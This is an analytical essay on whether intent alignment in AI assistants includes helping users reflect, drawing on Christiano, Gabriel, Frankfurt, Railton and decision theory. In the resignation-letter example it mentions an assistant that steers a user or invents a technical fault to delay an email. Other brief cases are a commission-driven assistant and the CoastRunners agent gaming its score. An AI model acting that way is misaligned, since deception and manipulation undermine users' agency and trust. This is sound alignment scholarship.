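# Does serving what a user wants already require helping the user reflect?

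## Intent alignment, reflection and how they might be linked

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants it to do. The term is used in AI alignment, a field of research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Intent alignment concerns the system's motive, so an intent-aligned system can still fail to do what the user wants. Reflection is a person's own thinking about what they want, why they want it and whether they stand by it.

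Intent alignment and reflection may be linked because people often ask for things they have not thought through. Someone may want one thing while angry and another the next morning, or may not yet know which of two jobs they prefer. An assistant that tries to do what such a person wants cannot rely on the request alone. If doing what the person wants includes helping them work out what that is, then part of the effort to improve human judgment is AI alignment work. Otherwise, that effort is separate and belongs to wisdom research, which aims to improve people's deliberation and judgment with or without AI.

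### Christiano's definition

The definition comes from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". For an assistant, H is the user. Christiano noted that this is narrower than some other definitions of alignment, because it covers only getting an AI to try to do the right thing. The aligned AI still has to work out what the right thing is, and it may fail, as a person might.

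Christiano modeled intent alignment on a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants. Such an assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a bad side effect, or foresee it without knowing that H would mind. They may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. More knowledge or ability would make them a better assistant but not, in Christiano's terms, a more aligned one. He extended the point to moral and psychological errors, so an assistant that misjudges a user's state of mind and acts on that misjudgment in good faith has made a mistake without becoming misaligned.

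Two Latin terms from philosophy make this more exact. An assistant is aligned de dicto ("about what is said") if its goal is to do what the user wants, whatever that turns out to be. It is aligned de re ("about the thing") if it aims at the particular thing the user in fact wants. In Christiano's example, the assistant thinks that H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned de dicto because it is trying to do what H wants, but it is not aligned de re because H does not want it to buy apples. Christiano defines alignment de dicto, and he counts this assistant as aligned.

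An assistant can also do what the user wants and still be misaligned on Christiano's definition. Suppose the user wants oranges, and the assistant buys them only because the orange seller pays it a commission. It is trying to do what the user wants, but its aim is the commission, and it would have bought turnips for a higher one.

Christiano granted that the de re reading would also be defensible. He preferred the narrower reading because the broader one includes many subproblems that he thought were much less urgent and likely to need different techniques. Others dispute this way of dividing the research.

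Christiano also called the definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. Christiano thought it would be a mistake to equate an AI's motive with the objective that its training optimized, because evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, and it would be wrong to conclude that humans are after reproductive fitness. He found "what H wants" even more problematic, and people who accept the definition can disagree about which of a person's wants it refers to.

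### The link in Christiano's early writing

Reflection entered the picture before the 2018 definition did. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) is about AI systems that stay open to correction. Other writers had often used the word "corrigible" for narrow behaviors, such as respecting an off-switch. Christiano used it as broadly as he could, for an AI that helps its user to:

- figure out whether they built the right AI, and correct any mistakes;
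- remain informed about the AI's behavior and avoid unpleasant surprises;
- make better decisions and clarify their preferences;
- acquire resources and remain in effective control of them;
- ensure that their AI systems continue to do all of this.

Better decisions and clearer preferences are thus on the same list as control over the machine. Christiano explained why an AI would do these things by describing an "act-based" agent, which considers the user's short-term preferences, including a preference for the agent to be corrigible. When the user presses the off button, the agent turns off because the user prefers that, and it needs no special machinery to do so. It would likewise help the user clarify their preferences because the user would like that help. Christiano accordingly claimed that such an agent will be corrigible "if we want it to be". His argument gives no reason to expect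 the help where the user does not want it.

Christiano's 2018 definition came with a similar remark, that an aligned AI would also try to do what H wants when clarifying H's preferences. It should decide whether to ask if H prefers apples or oranges by weighing how important the decision is to H, how confident it is in its current guess and how annoying the question would be. It may still misjudge when it is acceptable to interrupt, and so keep quiet when it would have been better to ask.

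The fruit example supports less than the 2017 list does. It shows that a faithful assistant sometimes has to ask a question, but not that it has to help anyone think. The person already knows they prefer oranges, and the assistant can learn this by asking one short question. Making a better decision can require the user to find out something that neither of them knows yet.

Christiano also placed some thinking about human wants outside alignment. He had earlier used "the alignment problem" to mean building AI systems that share human values, which would include clarifying those values. In 2018 he wanted a term that would separate the narrower problem from "understanding what humans want" and "solving philosophy". Yet he also wrote that clarifying "what H wants" is part of the alignment problem. The two remarks are compatible if alignment includes settling what the phrase means but not discovering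 what people want.

He drew the same boundary for humanity as a whole. In an interview with Filan (2021), host of the podcast AXRP, Christiano used the name "intent alignment" and then described some risks that he did not class as alignment problems. The one that scared him most was that humanity's deliberation about what it wants, and about how people should live together, might go badly once machines do much of the thinking. He considered this risk very similar to misalignment in that people do not get many tries. A society that has gone down a bad path will by then be content with where it is, and there is nobody outside it to point out the error.

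### Five kinds of help

An assistant can respond to a user's unclear or doubtful wants in several ways, and much of the disagreement depends on which one a writer has in mind.

- A clarifying question asks for something that the user knows and the assistant does not, such as whether to buy apples or oranges.
- Supplying information means telling the user a fact that bears on the choice. In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the January 2026 document that sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, one example is a model that fixes the bug it was asked to fix and points out others that it noticed.
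- A prompt to reflect is a question or remark meant to make the user work out something that they do not yet know about their own wants. *Full-Stack Alignment*, a 2025 paper on building richer accounts of human values into AI, has the example of a user interested in "healthy living". *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that the assistant find out which aspects of health the user cares about, perhaps joy in physical activity more than good biomarkers.
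- A challenge is an open statement of disagreement that leaves the decision with the user. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Anthropic wants the model to voice its concerns and then attempt the fix in the user's way.
- Steering means moving the user toward a conclusion that the assistant has chosen. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives an example of what to avoid: a user who is short of money and needs little from the product asks about paid plans, and the assistant urges an upgrade.

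The same question can clarify what a user wants or prompt the user to reflect, depending on whether the user already has the answer. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a method for drawing out users' values through conversation with a language model. It starts from the view that people rarely have ready-made preferences in new situations and form them by reflecting. If so, asking users what they want can change what they want as well as reveal it.

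Steering is harder to recognize, because an assistant can steer with questions, facts and objections. "Have you thought about how this will look in a year?" may be a sincere prompt, or a first step toward an answer the assistant has already picked. *Full-Stack Alignment* calls it an open research question how to tell genuine help with value-laden decisions from subtle manipulation.

### A resignation letter at midnight

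Suppose that at midnight a user tells an assistant with access to their email to immediately send their manager the resignation letter saved in the drafts folder. The assistant does not know what happened that day, or whether the user has planned this for months.

The assistant could ask a clarifying question, such as whether the resignation letter should also go to the personnel department. The user can answer at once, and the answer doesn't affect the decision to resign. The assistant could also supply information, such as that under the contract in the user's files, anyone who resigns before the end of the month loses the annual bonus. This takes only a few seconds to read, and a user who didn't already know it may want to wait two weeks before resigning.

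To prompt reflection, the assistant might ask whether the user wants to leave the job or to get away from something that happened today. The user may not know until they stop and think, and may resent the question. To challenge the user, the assistant would go further and say that sending the letter tonight looks like a mistake, since the manager will not read it before morning anyway. It would add that it will send the letter if the user still wants it to. An assistant that steers has already decided that the user should stay. It might list the dangers of leaving and omit the reasons to go, or invent a technical fault to delay the email until the user's mood has passed.

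More than one of these responses can be aligned under Christiano's definition. An assistant that sends the letter at once is aligned if it is trying to do what the user wants and takes the request at face value. If the user is horrified the next morning, the assistant made an error of knowledge. An assistant that first asks a question can also be aligned, if it asks because it doubts that the user wants the letter sent tonight. Both have the right motive but make different guesses about this user. They may also interpret "want" differently. The user's narrow want, as they would state it now without further thought, is for the letter to go out. Their idealized want, which they would have with more information or thought, may be the same or the opposite.

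OpenAI's *Model Spec* contains rules that bear on such a request. The October 2025 version gives sending an email as an example of an action that can be difficult or impossible to reverse, and calls for extra care. The assistant should lean toward seeking confirmation before a costly action if the user may have made a mistake in the message, but OpenAI's examples are slips such as a forgotten "not", and the midnight request contains no slip. A more relevant passage permits, but does not require, the assistant to push back politely when a request runs counter to the user's best interests, as far as it can reasonably infer them, while respecting the user's final decision. OpenAI has since reorganized the document around five values, among them faithfulness to human intent and human agency, according to the release note of October 29, 2026 in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*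 (2026).

### Three possible answers

One answer is that serving a user faithfully always includes helping them reflect. Trying to do what a person wants requires trying to find out what that is, and when the person is unsure, finding out depends on their own thinking. *The limits of corrigibility*, a reply to Christiano's work, similarly claims that outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires figuring out human values, and that this matters more as the AI's decisions become more powerful and long-term. The word "always" is a problem for this answer, because a user who asks for a distance in miles instead of kilometers seems to have nothing to reflect on.

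A more moderate answer is that faithful service includes helping the user reflect under certain conditions. These might include high stakes, an action that is hard to undo, signs that the user is in doubt, and the user's willingness to be asked. Christiano's considerations about when to ask are already conditional in this way. On this view, in the resignation letter case, an assistant that had helped the user compare job offers for three months would have much less reason to ask anything than one that had never heard of the plan.

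The third answer is that faithful service never includes help with reflection, which is a separate good. On this view, the assistant that sends the letter has done its whole job, like a taxi driver who takes a passenger to the address given without asking whether the visit is wise. Supporters can cite a danger described in *Full-Stack Alignment*, that an assistant which tries to infer a user's "true" values may project arbitrary interpretations onto their behavior. The paper also describes the opposite danger, that an assistant which serves expressed wants reinforces impulses the user would later reject. The third view accepts that this second danger is real but leaves it to wisdom research, and holds that an assistant can be perfectly intent-aligned without removing it.

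## Which of a person's wants an assistant is meant to serve

A user who asks an assistant at midnight to send a resignation letter may also want to keep their annual bonus, get away from a particular manager, and avoid making decisions in anger. An assistant that serves one of these wants may act against another, so "do what the user wants" is incomplete until someone says which want counts.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguished six things an AI could be aligned with, mainly for the simple case of one person and one AI agent. He looked for faults in each that the next might fix, so the list runs roughly from what the user says to what is good or right. The six differ in how much reason they give an assistant to make its user think, though Gabriel was not writing about reflection.

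### Gabriel's six candidates

Gabriel first considered an agent that does what the user instructs it to do. On this reading, the assistant sends the letter and has no reason to prompt the user to think. If the draft still has a blank where the last working day should be, the assistant sends it with the blank. Gabriel objected to this literalism, citing King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and an AI agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that kept circling for a high score instead of finishing the race. Some designs still treat the AI as a tool that only carries out its user's directions.

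If the assistant follows the user's expressed intentions instead, it notices the blank and asks about the date, but it still sends the letter tonight. Gabriel warned that an intention can be irrational or misinformed. He also drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described intentions as parts of larger plans that people leave partly unfilled. Suppose that last week the user asked the assistant to plan a house deposit around the bonus. That plan now conflicts with the intention to send the letter, and a faithful assistant would have to mention it. The user might then need to think about which plan to keep. Without such a conflict, the assistant has no reason on this reading to prompt the user to reflect.

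An assistant that follows revealed preferences does what the user's behavior shows they prefer. Suppose the user has written four resignation letters late at night this year and deleted each one in the morning. The assistant might conclude that the user prefers to stay, and hold back a new one. But a person who longs to leave and keeps losing their nerve would have the same record. Gabriel calls this problem "degeneracy": many different sets of goals can explain the same behavior. Behavior also gives little evidence about choices people rarely face, such as whether to resign. Following revealed preferences doesn't require prompting the user to reflect, since the assistant is supposed to learn by watching.

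Gabriel had other objections to revealed preferences. People choose things that harm them, for example through ignorance or addiction, and some want to harm others. People also adapt to bad conditions. A user who has put up with a bullying manager for ten years may have stopped expecting anything better, and their past choices would then be evidence against leaving. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) described an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. They noted that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or showing what they value.

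An assistant that serves informed preferences does what the user would want it to do if they were rational and informed. This is the first candidate under which the bonus matters even if the user has never mentioned it. If the user would wait two weeks after learning about the bonus, then waiting is what they want in the relevant sense. The assistant can find out by telling them, but the definition also allows it to predict the answer and hold the letter without telling them. A prompt to reflect becomes useful when the missing information is about the user, such as whether they will still want to leave tomorrow.

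Gabriel saw two problems with serving informed preferences. First, someone has to choose the "corrective lens or filter" that turns observed preferences into informed ones. Second, following David Hume, he noted that someone can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any goal. A user who wants to wreck the manager's project by leaving tonight may want it just as much when fully informed. Some philosophers reply that reason also rules out worthless goals, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass. Gabriel thought this idea of reason was too contested to rely on.

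The next option is to serve the user's interests, which means doing what is objectively best for them. Widely accepted elements of well-being include health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships. The assistant would consider whether the job is making the user ill and how long their savings would last. It could in principle decide without consulting them, as a guardian might, but the user's interest in autonomy counts against that. Gabriel and colleagues noted in 2024 that these elements can conflict, as when someone's wishes are incompatible with their long-term health, and expected guidance to come partly from users themselves. An assistant weighing the user's health against their income therefore has a reason to ask which matters more to them, and the user may have to think before answering.

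The last candidate is values, meaning that the agent does what morality requires by the standards of either the individual or society. Gabriel preferred this option, in the form of principles that give the user some control over the agent but set fixed limits. One of his examples is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which says people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Resigning from a job rarely harms anyone in that sense, so the assistant would send the letter. The result could differ if the user's own values set the standard. If the user believes in never abandoning colleagues before a deadline and has one on Friday, the assistant would have reason to mention the conflict.

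Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, found Gabriel's account of values too vague to use. They borrowed a definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, on which values are criteria that people use in choosing and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. When someone picks a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, wanting a place that allows intimacy is a value, while needing it to be open is only practical. They had a language model interview 500 Americans about the values that should shape answers to three divisive questions, and participants reported that they came away with a clearer idea of what was important to them. If an assistant finds out a user's values this way, it is already prompting the user to reflect.

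Interests and values can both override what the user wants, even if "wants" is understood broadly, so intent alignment has to aim at something closer to the first four candidates. Developers have often not chosen among them. Most train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) pointed out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that this method treats a deep moral commitment and a passing taste alike.

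Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also analyzed 1,500 short written answers, from people in 75 countries, about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, others expert opinion, and others a willingness to give unpopular views, so even a plainly stated want can leave open what would satisfy it. The answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale regarded them as "top of mind" preferences, not considered ones.

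*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so an assistant should treat a preference as evidence of what someone values, not as the target itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with the AI. If so, some wants do not exist until the assistant asks about them.

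### What Christiano meant by "want"

Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment left the meaning of "what H wants" open. He said more about it in the comments on the post, mostly in reply to Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy. Dai described a user who is wrong about their own true values and so wants the assistant to do something harmful. Dai argued that an assistant that obliges would count as aligned by Christiano's definition, but not by the one published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, which required an aligned system to reliably pursue beneficial goals.

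Christiano replied that if the disagreement was about wants and true values, it was mainly a problem of communication. By "want" he meant "some hard-to-define idealization" and not a narrow concept. Adding "truly" to "values" was, for him, only emphasis. Elsewhere in the discussion he separated three targets that one might care about:

- what is good in the realist sense, meaning that it is good whatever anyone thinks of it;
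- what the user "actually wants" in some idealized sense;
- what the user "currently wants" in some narrow sense.

He said that he did not mean the narrow want, and that the good and the idealized want seemed to him pretty similar.

Christiano defended his use of the word "want" by appeal to ordinary English. If someone is trying to help you get what you want, and they fail to notice or pass on a consideration that would completely change your mind, most people would say they made a mistake. A travel agent who books the beach hotel you asked for, but forgets to mention that the beach is closed all summer, has not given you what you wanted. Christiano concluded that the usual meaning of "want" already includes "at least mild idealization".

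"Mild" here describes the size of the correction, which can still have a large effect. The clause about the bonus is a single fact that the user would immediately accept as relevant, but it might reverse their decision to resign tonight. A far-reaching idealization changes more about the person, perhaps by adding years of experience, a new understanding of their own motives, or moral arguments they have never heard. It could change what they want slightly or a great deal.

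Christiano's argument from ordinary English usage is convincing for mild idealization but gives much less support to the far-reaching kind. Nobody would say the travel agent made a mistake by not mentioning an argument against tourism that might have persuaded the client after a year of study. Yet Christiano treated "what H wants" and "what H truly values" as the same thing, and finding a person's true values might take a great deal of thought. His definition may therefore need a stronger idealization than ordinary usage can justify.

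Christiano's use of the word "mistake" also matters, because under his definition a mistake does not make an assistant misaligned. If the assistant never opened the contract and so missed the clause about the bonus, it was careless or unlucky. If it read the clause, expected it to change the user's mind and kept quiet, it was no longer trying to do what the user wants in Christiano's sense. That silence could still be aligned if "want" meant the narrow want.

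Dai replied that in everyday use, both "want" and "values" refer to a person's current understanding of what they want, so people would often be confused if Christiano used either word for something deeper. Dai suggested adding adjectives, and admitted to having perhaps once understood the idealized meaning and then forgotten it. Christiano said he was not very attached to his usage.

Dai's prediction looks right. Six years later, Klingefjord and colleagues described alignment with "operator intent" as building systems that do what the user tells them to do. They objected that the operator may not yet know everything important in the situation. That is a fair criticism of the narrow reading, which Christiano had already rejected.

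### Dai's test case

Christiano had asked Dai for an example of an error that someone could make if moral truths exist independently of people's attitudes, but that would have no counterpart if they don't. Dai described a user who says they want to find their true values by doing X and asks the assistant to help. Dai didn't specify X, but suppose it is a three-month retreat run by a charismatic teacher who forbids contact with outsiders.

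If the assistant serves the narrow want, it only needs to check that the user really wants to go, perhaps ask about dates and diet, and then book the place. If it aims at what is good in the realist sense, it can use its understanding of ethics to judge whether such a retreat is a reliable way to discover true values. If it isn't, Dai wrote, the assistant could warn the user or refuse to help. Dai added that even an assistant uncertain about the nature of morality could warn that the retreat might lock the user into the wrong values too early.

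Dai thought the narrow check was all an assistant could do if there were no independent moral truths. Christiano disagreed, because under his idealized sense of "want", a person can say "I'd like to deliberate in way X" and be wrong. Wants can depend on facts that the person doesn't know, so an owner can be mistaken even about what they want their own robot to do. The assistant could therefore, without any theory of moral truth, tell the user that many people leave such retreats holding the teacher's opinions, and ask whether the user wants that.

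Christiano's answer works for the retreat, because the user would recognize the danger once they heard about it. It doesn't settle a harder case, in which the user knows all the facts and still thinks that obedience to a teacher is the best way to find one's values. The idealized want is what the user would want after thinking well, but the user and the assistant disagree about what thinking well is. If the assistant applies the user's standard, the retreat counts as thinking well. If it applies a different standard, it has to defend that standard on grounds other than what the user wants. A realist can at least say that one method leads to the truth more reliably than another, but the assistant would then need to know which one does.

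So the case shows that the narrow reading is wrong and the idealized one is incomplete. Mildly correcting a person's wants doesn't require settling which method of reflection is best, but far-reaching idealization does, because different methods may lead the same person to different values.

### Frankfurt and Railton

Philosophers distinguished a person's wants from their better-considered wants long before anyone applied the distinction to AI. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their will. Many animals have first-order desires, which are desires to do one thing or another. Only human beings, he thought, also want to have certain desires and motives, and want to be different from what they are.

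Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire, and a second-order volition as a wish that a particular desire be one's will, meaning the desire that actually produces action. Frankfurt called someone with no second-order volitions, who does not care which desires move them, a "wanton". A smoker who longs for a cigarette but wishes not to act on the longing has a second-order volition. If that smoker asks an assistant to order cigarettes, placing the order serves the longing but goes against the wish.

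The user at midnight may be in the same position. They want to send the letter, but they may also want not to make decisions out of anger. If so, they already have both wants, and the assistant can take the second into account without imagining an improved version of the user. It may have to ask, though, because the request does not show whether the user is acting out of anger or minds doing so. Second-order wants also should not always take priority. Someone may wish never to be a quitter only because a parent drilled it into them, and may be better off acting on their desire to leave.

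In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) tried to explain what is good for someone, apart from questions of morality, by imagining an improved version of that person. The improved version of an actual person, A, is A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, knows everything about himself and his circumstances, and makes no errors in working out how to reach his goals. To find out what is good for A, Railton asked what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want" if A+ were in A's actual situation.

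According to *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton tries to avoid the conditional fallacy by defining A's good as what A+ would advise A to want. This fallacy is the mistake of defining something by what would be the case under a certain condition, when the condition itself would change the thing. A+ already knows how every job would turn out, so he has no wish to talk a career decision over with a friend, but A doesn't know and might gain a lot from such a talk. If A's good were whatever A+ wants for himself, it would never include reflection, because A+ no longer needs it. As an adviser, though, A+ can take A's ignorance into account and recommend that A stop and think.

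Rosati (1995) called theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts and noted that they need refinement, since not everything a fully informed person would want herself to want is part of her own good. A woman who knows all the facts may want to give up her career to nurse a friend, even though this would leave her much worse off. An assistant that serves her wants would help her do it, while one that serves only her good might object.

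Richard Brandt proposed a test that starts from the desires a person already has. As Loeb (1995) reports, Brandt counted as rational the desires that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", roughly the greatest possible criticism by facts and logic. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, repeats Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt would have the professor ask whether he would prefer the new position after such a process. An assistant could help with a modest version of this by laying out facts and arguments for the professor to think through, though it could not turn him into A+, his idealized self.

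Railton's theory also joins informed preferences and interests, which Gabriel kept separate. The wants that A+ would have for A are called A's "objective interests", as Zhuang (2025) explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. On this view, a person's informed preferences determine their interests, so an assistant that serves one serves the other. However, neither Railton nor Brandt was defining a helper's motives. An assistant could use A+'s advice as its best guide to what the user wants, whether or not that advice determines what is good for the user.

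### Enoch's question

The reason for correcting a person's wants is less obvious than it seems. *Ideal Decisions* (2005) presents the difficulty as a choice between two explanations. Something might be in a person's interest because their idealized self would choose it, or their idealized self might choose it because it is in their interest. In the second case, its value does not come from being chosen.

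David Enoch raised a challenge of this kind in his 2005 article "Why Idealize?". Sobel (2009) sets out the argument and replies to it in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. Enoch's target was views on which a person's attitudes make things good for them. Idealized versions of these views rely on corrected desires, and Enoch compared correcting desires to charging a watch's battery. Charging the battery makes sense because the watch is supposed to track the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the time were simply whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to charge the battery. Similarly, correcting a person's desires makes sense if the desires track something that is good anyway. If the desires themselves make things good, Enoch saw no reason to prefer the corrected ones.

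One defense of using idealized desires is that they give more plausible results, since people want things that turn out badly for them. Enoch replied that many theories could be built to give the right results, so a theory needs some further reason in its favor. Another defense is that people already check their desires against the facts before trusting them. Enoch took this practice as a sign that people believe in values independent of their desires. He conceded that his argument does not apply to a theory that openly aims to revise the ordinary understanding of value.

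Enoch's question of why we should idealize a person's wants is a problem for only one of Christiano's three targets, the idealized want. Someone who cares about the good in the realist sense can correct a user's wants to make them a better guide to the good, just as people charge their watches so that they show the right time. Someone who cares about the narrow want doesn't correct it. Someone who cares about the idealized want needs another reason to correct the user's wants, unless idealized wants matter only as evidence of what is good.

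Sobel quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams's remark that any rational agent who deliberates has "a general interest in being factually informed". If so, users already want their factual mistakes corrected, and correcting them doesn't impose an outside standard. In a well-known example of Williams's, a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix petrol with tonic because he thinks the petrol is gin. Stopping him serves what he already wants.

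Sobel criticizes Williams's reason for correcting desires and prefers a different one, that a desire based on a false picture of something is in a sense not a desire for that thing as it really is. He compares the correction to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean the person's palate between flavors and vary the order, so that each flavor gets a fair trial. They can do this without any prior view about which flavor should win. Correcting desires, he argues, likewise gives the person an accurate idea of what each option would be like and lets them respond to it.

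Sobel's answer seems sufficient for the cases that matter most to an assistant. It explains why false beliefs should not control the outcome, and it doesn't assume that the assistant knows what is good for the user. It also fits how people behave. Visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good without feeling that the locals' tastes are replacing their own.

### How far the reply reaches

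The essay *On the limits of idealized values* contains cases that test how much correction a person already wants. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot without consciousness. Betty feels passionate about a cause, but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from wanting to impress a friend and fit in. In another case, a philosophical argument changes a person's mind.

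Both replies to Enoch apply to Alfred's case, since he wants a living animal to be happy and there is no such animal. The bonus clause example is the same kind of case, because the user is picturing a resignation that costs nothing.

Betty's case is less clear. The correction changes no fact about the cause itself, so a general interest in facts about the world does not settle whether she wants it. It serves a want she already has only if she cares where her passions come from, as Frankfurt thought persons typically do. Some people don't mind having joined a good cause to impress a friend. The discovery would be trivial to them, and an assistant that pressed it on them would not be serving a want they have.

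The reply is even harder to apply to philosophical argument. Suppose a user gives money to the local museum, and a year of reading moral philosophy would persuade them to give it all to strangers abroad. They may well want to avoid moral error, but it is disputed whether their present view is an error, and other books might have led them to a different conclusion. The assistant can't work out which books to recommend from the user's wish to be right, which is the difficulty the harder version of Dai's case raised.

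Even when a user wants correction, other wants compete with that one. At midnight the wish to be well informed may be faint and the wish to send the letter overwhelming. Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, gives authority to what people actually want for its own sake, and treats facts as relevant only to how they can get it. Enoch replied that Hubin, too, must explain why some of a person's actual desires count and others don't. The same question arises for an assistant that puts the user's weaker wish for information ahead of the stronger wish to act. One practical answer is to consider how much serving the weaker wish would frustrate the stronger one. Reading one sentence about the bonus delays the letter by only seconds, whereas a long conversation about the user's motives would be harder to justify.

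There are also limits to how well informed anyone can become. Sobel had earlier argued against full-information theories by pointing out that nobody could have an accurate idea of all their possible first kisses, because someone who had experienced many of them could no longer have a first kiss. Resigning from a first job may be similar, because someone who knew from experience what leaving a dozen jobs feels like would be a different person from the one who is deciding.

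Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, argued that once a theory counts some desires as mistaken, it is hard to stop before reaching an ideal observer who knows everything. The theory then seems to lose the connection between a person and their own good, which many philosophers considered one of its main attractions. Noggle proposed to preserve that connection by separating the central concerns that make someone who they are from more peripheral ones. An assistant could similarly correct the user's beliefs about the bonus freely, but leave alone the commitments they have built their life around unless they ask for help examining them.

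The reply that people already want correction therefore supports mild idealization well. It gives stronger support for telling people facts than for making them reflect, because nearly everyone wants the facts, while fewer people want to examine their own motives. *Ideal Decisions* quotes Railton's remark that people sometimes wonder whether something they desire is really good for them, typically because they feel that they know too little or have not reflected enough. This narrows the difference somewhat, since a user who wonders this aloud has shown that they want to think.

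### How much reflection each reading requires

If the assistant serves the narrow want, the user does not have to reflect. The assistant only needs to understand the request, and clarifying questions are enough for that. Frankfurt's distinction complicates this, because a wish not to act in anger can itself be a current want that the user would state at once if asked.

Serving a mildly idealized want mostly requires giving the user information. The assistant has to mention the bonus if it knows about it and expects it to matter. It also has to help the user reflect when only the user can work out what is missing, such as whether they want to leave the job or just escape tomorrow's meeting. A user who has compared job offers for three months has probably worked that out already, and then serving even the idealized want only requires sending the letter.

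Working out what a person would want under a far-reaching idealization takes much more thought than anyone can do overnight. Someone might need months of examining their ambitions to learn what they would want from their working life, and they might never finish. An assistant meant to serve these idealized wants would have to act on a guess in nearly every case, or keep putting off requests that the user is entitled to make.

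The definition does not specify who must do the thinking on either idealized reading. An assistant that could predict with certainty what the user would conclude could serve the idealized want without asking anything. But the assistant in the example does not know what happened that day, and the user's own thinking is the best evidence available. Some people also want to reach their conclusions themselves, so even an accurate prediction would leave out part of what they want.

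## When a faithful assistant should ask, inform or prompt thought

Christiano's assistant decides whether to ask about apples and oranges by weighing how much the choice matters, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be. In decision theory, the study of rational choice, these considerations are combined in one quantity, the value of information. An assistant can use it to decide whether to send the resignation letter immediately, ask a question, mention a fact or prompt the user to think. Reflection has value in this calculation only if it is likely to lead to a result that serves the user better, so the calculation doesn't assume that reflection is good in itself.

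### Calculating the value of a question

The assistant starts with what it could do now. It estimates how well each available action would turn out in each case it considers possible, weights those results by how likely the cases are, and picks the action with the highest expected result. Next it imagines asking. For each answer the user might give, it finds the action that would then be best, and it averages the expected results over the possible answers. Finally it subtracts what asking would cost the user in time and annoyance:

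*value of asking = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now − cost of asking*

The assistant should ask if the value of asking is positive. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the benefit of a clarifying question as the difference between the first two terms. In their example, a user requests an image of a family having breakfast, and the assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table. If the image is for a furniture catalog, the question about the table is probably worth more.

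Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the user would still stand by the resignation letter in the morning. The invented numbers below measure how well each outcome serves the user.

| | User would stand by the letter (0.9) | User would regret it (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Send now | +10 | −60 |
| Hold until morning | −5 | 0 |

Sending now has an expected result of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, and holding has one of 0.9 × −5 = −4.5, so an assistant that can't find out any more should send the letter. If the assistant could learn for certain which kind of user this is by asking, it would send the letter in nine cases out of ten and hold it in the tenth, for an expected result of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Asking first is therefore worth 6 more than sending now, before subtracting the burden of asking.

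Now suppose the assistant also has to choose a font for the letter. A new font gives +1 if the user likes it and −1 if not, and keeping the draft's font gives 0. If the assistant is again 90% confident that the user will like the new font, using it has an expected result of 0.8. Asking and getting a perfect answer would raise this to 0.9, a gain of only 0.1, which almost any annoyance at being asked would outweigh. The assistant is as unsure about the font as about the letter, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to ask.

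Confidence still matters when the stakes are high. An assistant that had helped the user compare job offers for three months might put the chance at 0.99, and a perfect answer would then be worth only 0.6. At 0.8, sending and holding are equally good, and a perfect answer is worth 12, its maximum. Below 0.8, an assistant that can't ask should hold the letter.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same reasoning to an AI serving a person whose goals it does not know. It describes a game between a human and a robot, of a type now called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ (theta) that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. The robot therefore benefits from learning θ,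 and its designers don't need to add a rule that it should ask questions. This is close to alignment de dicto, because the robot's fixed aim is to serve the human's wants, whatever they turn out to be.

The human also has a reason to teach. In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips, a human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot might then infer a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would be worth 50. The human does better to make one of each, if the robot will interpret this as near-indifference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best way to do a task alone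 is not, in general, the best way to teach it.

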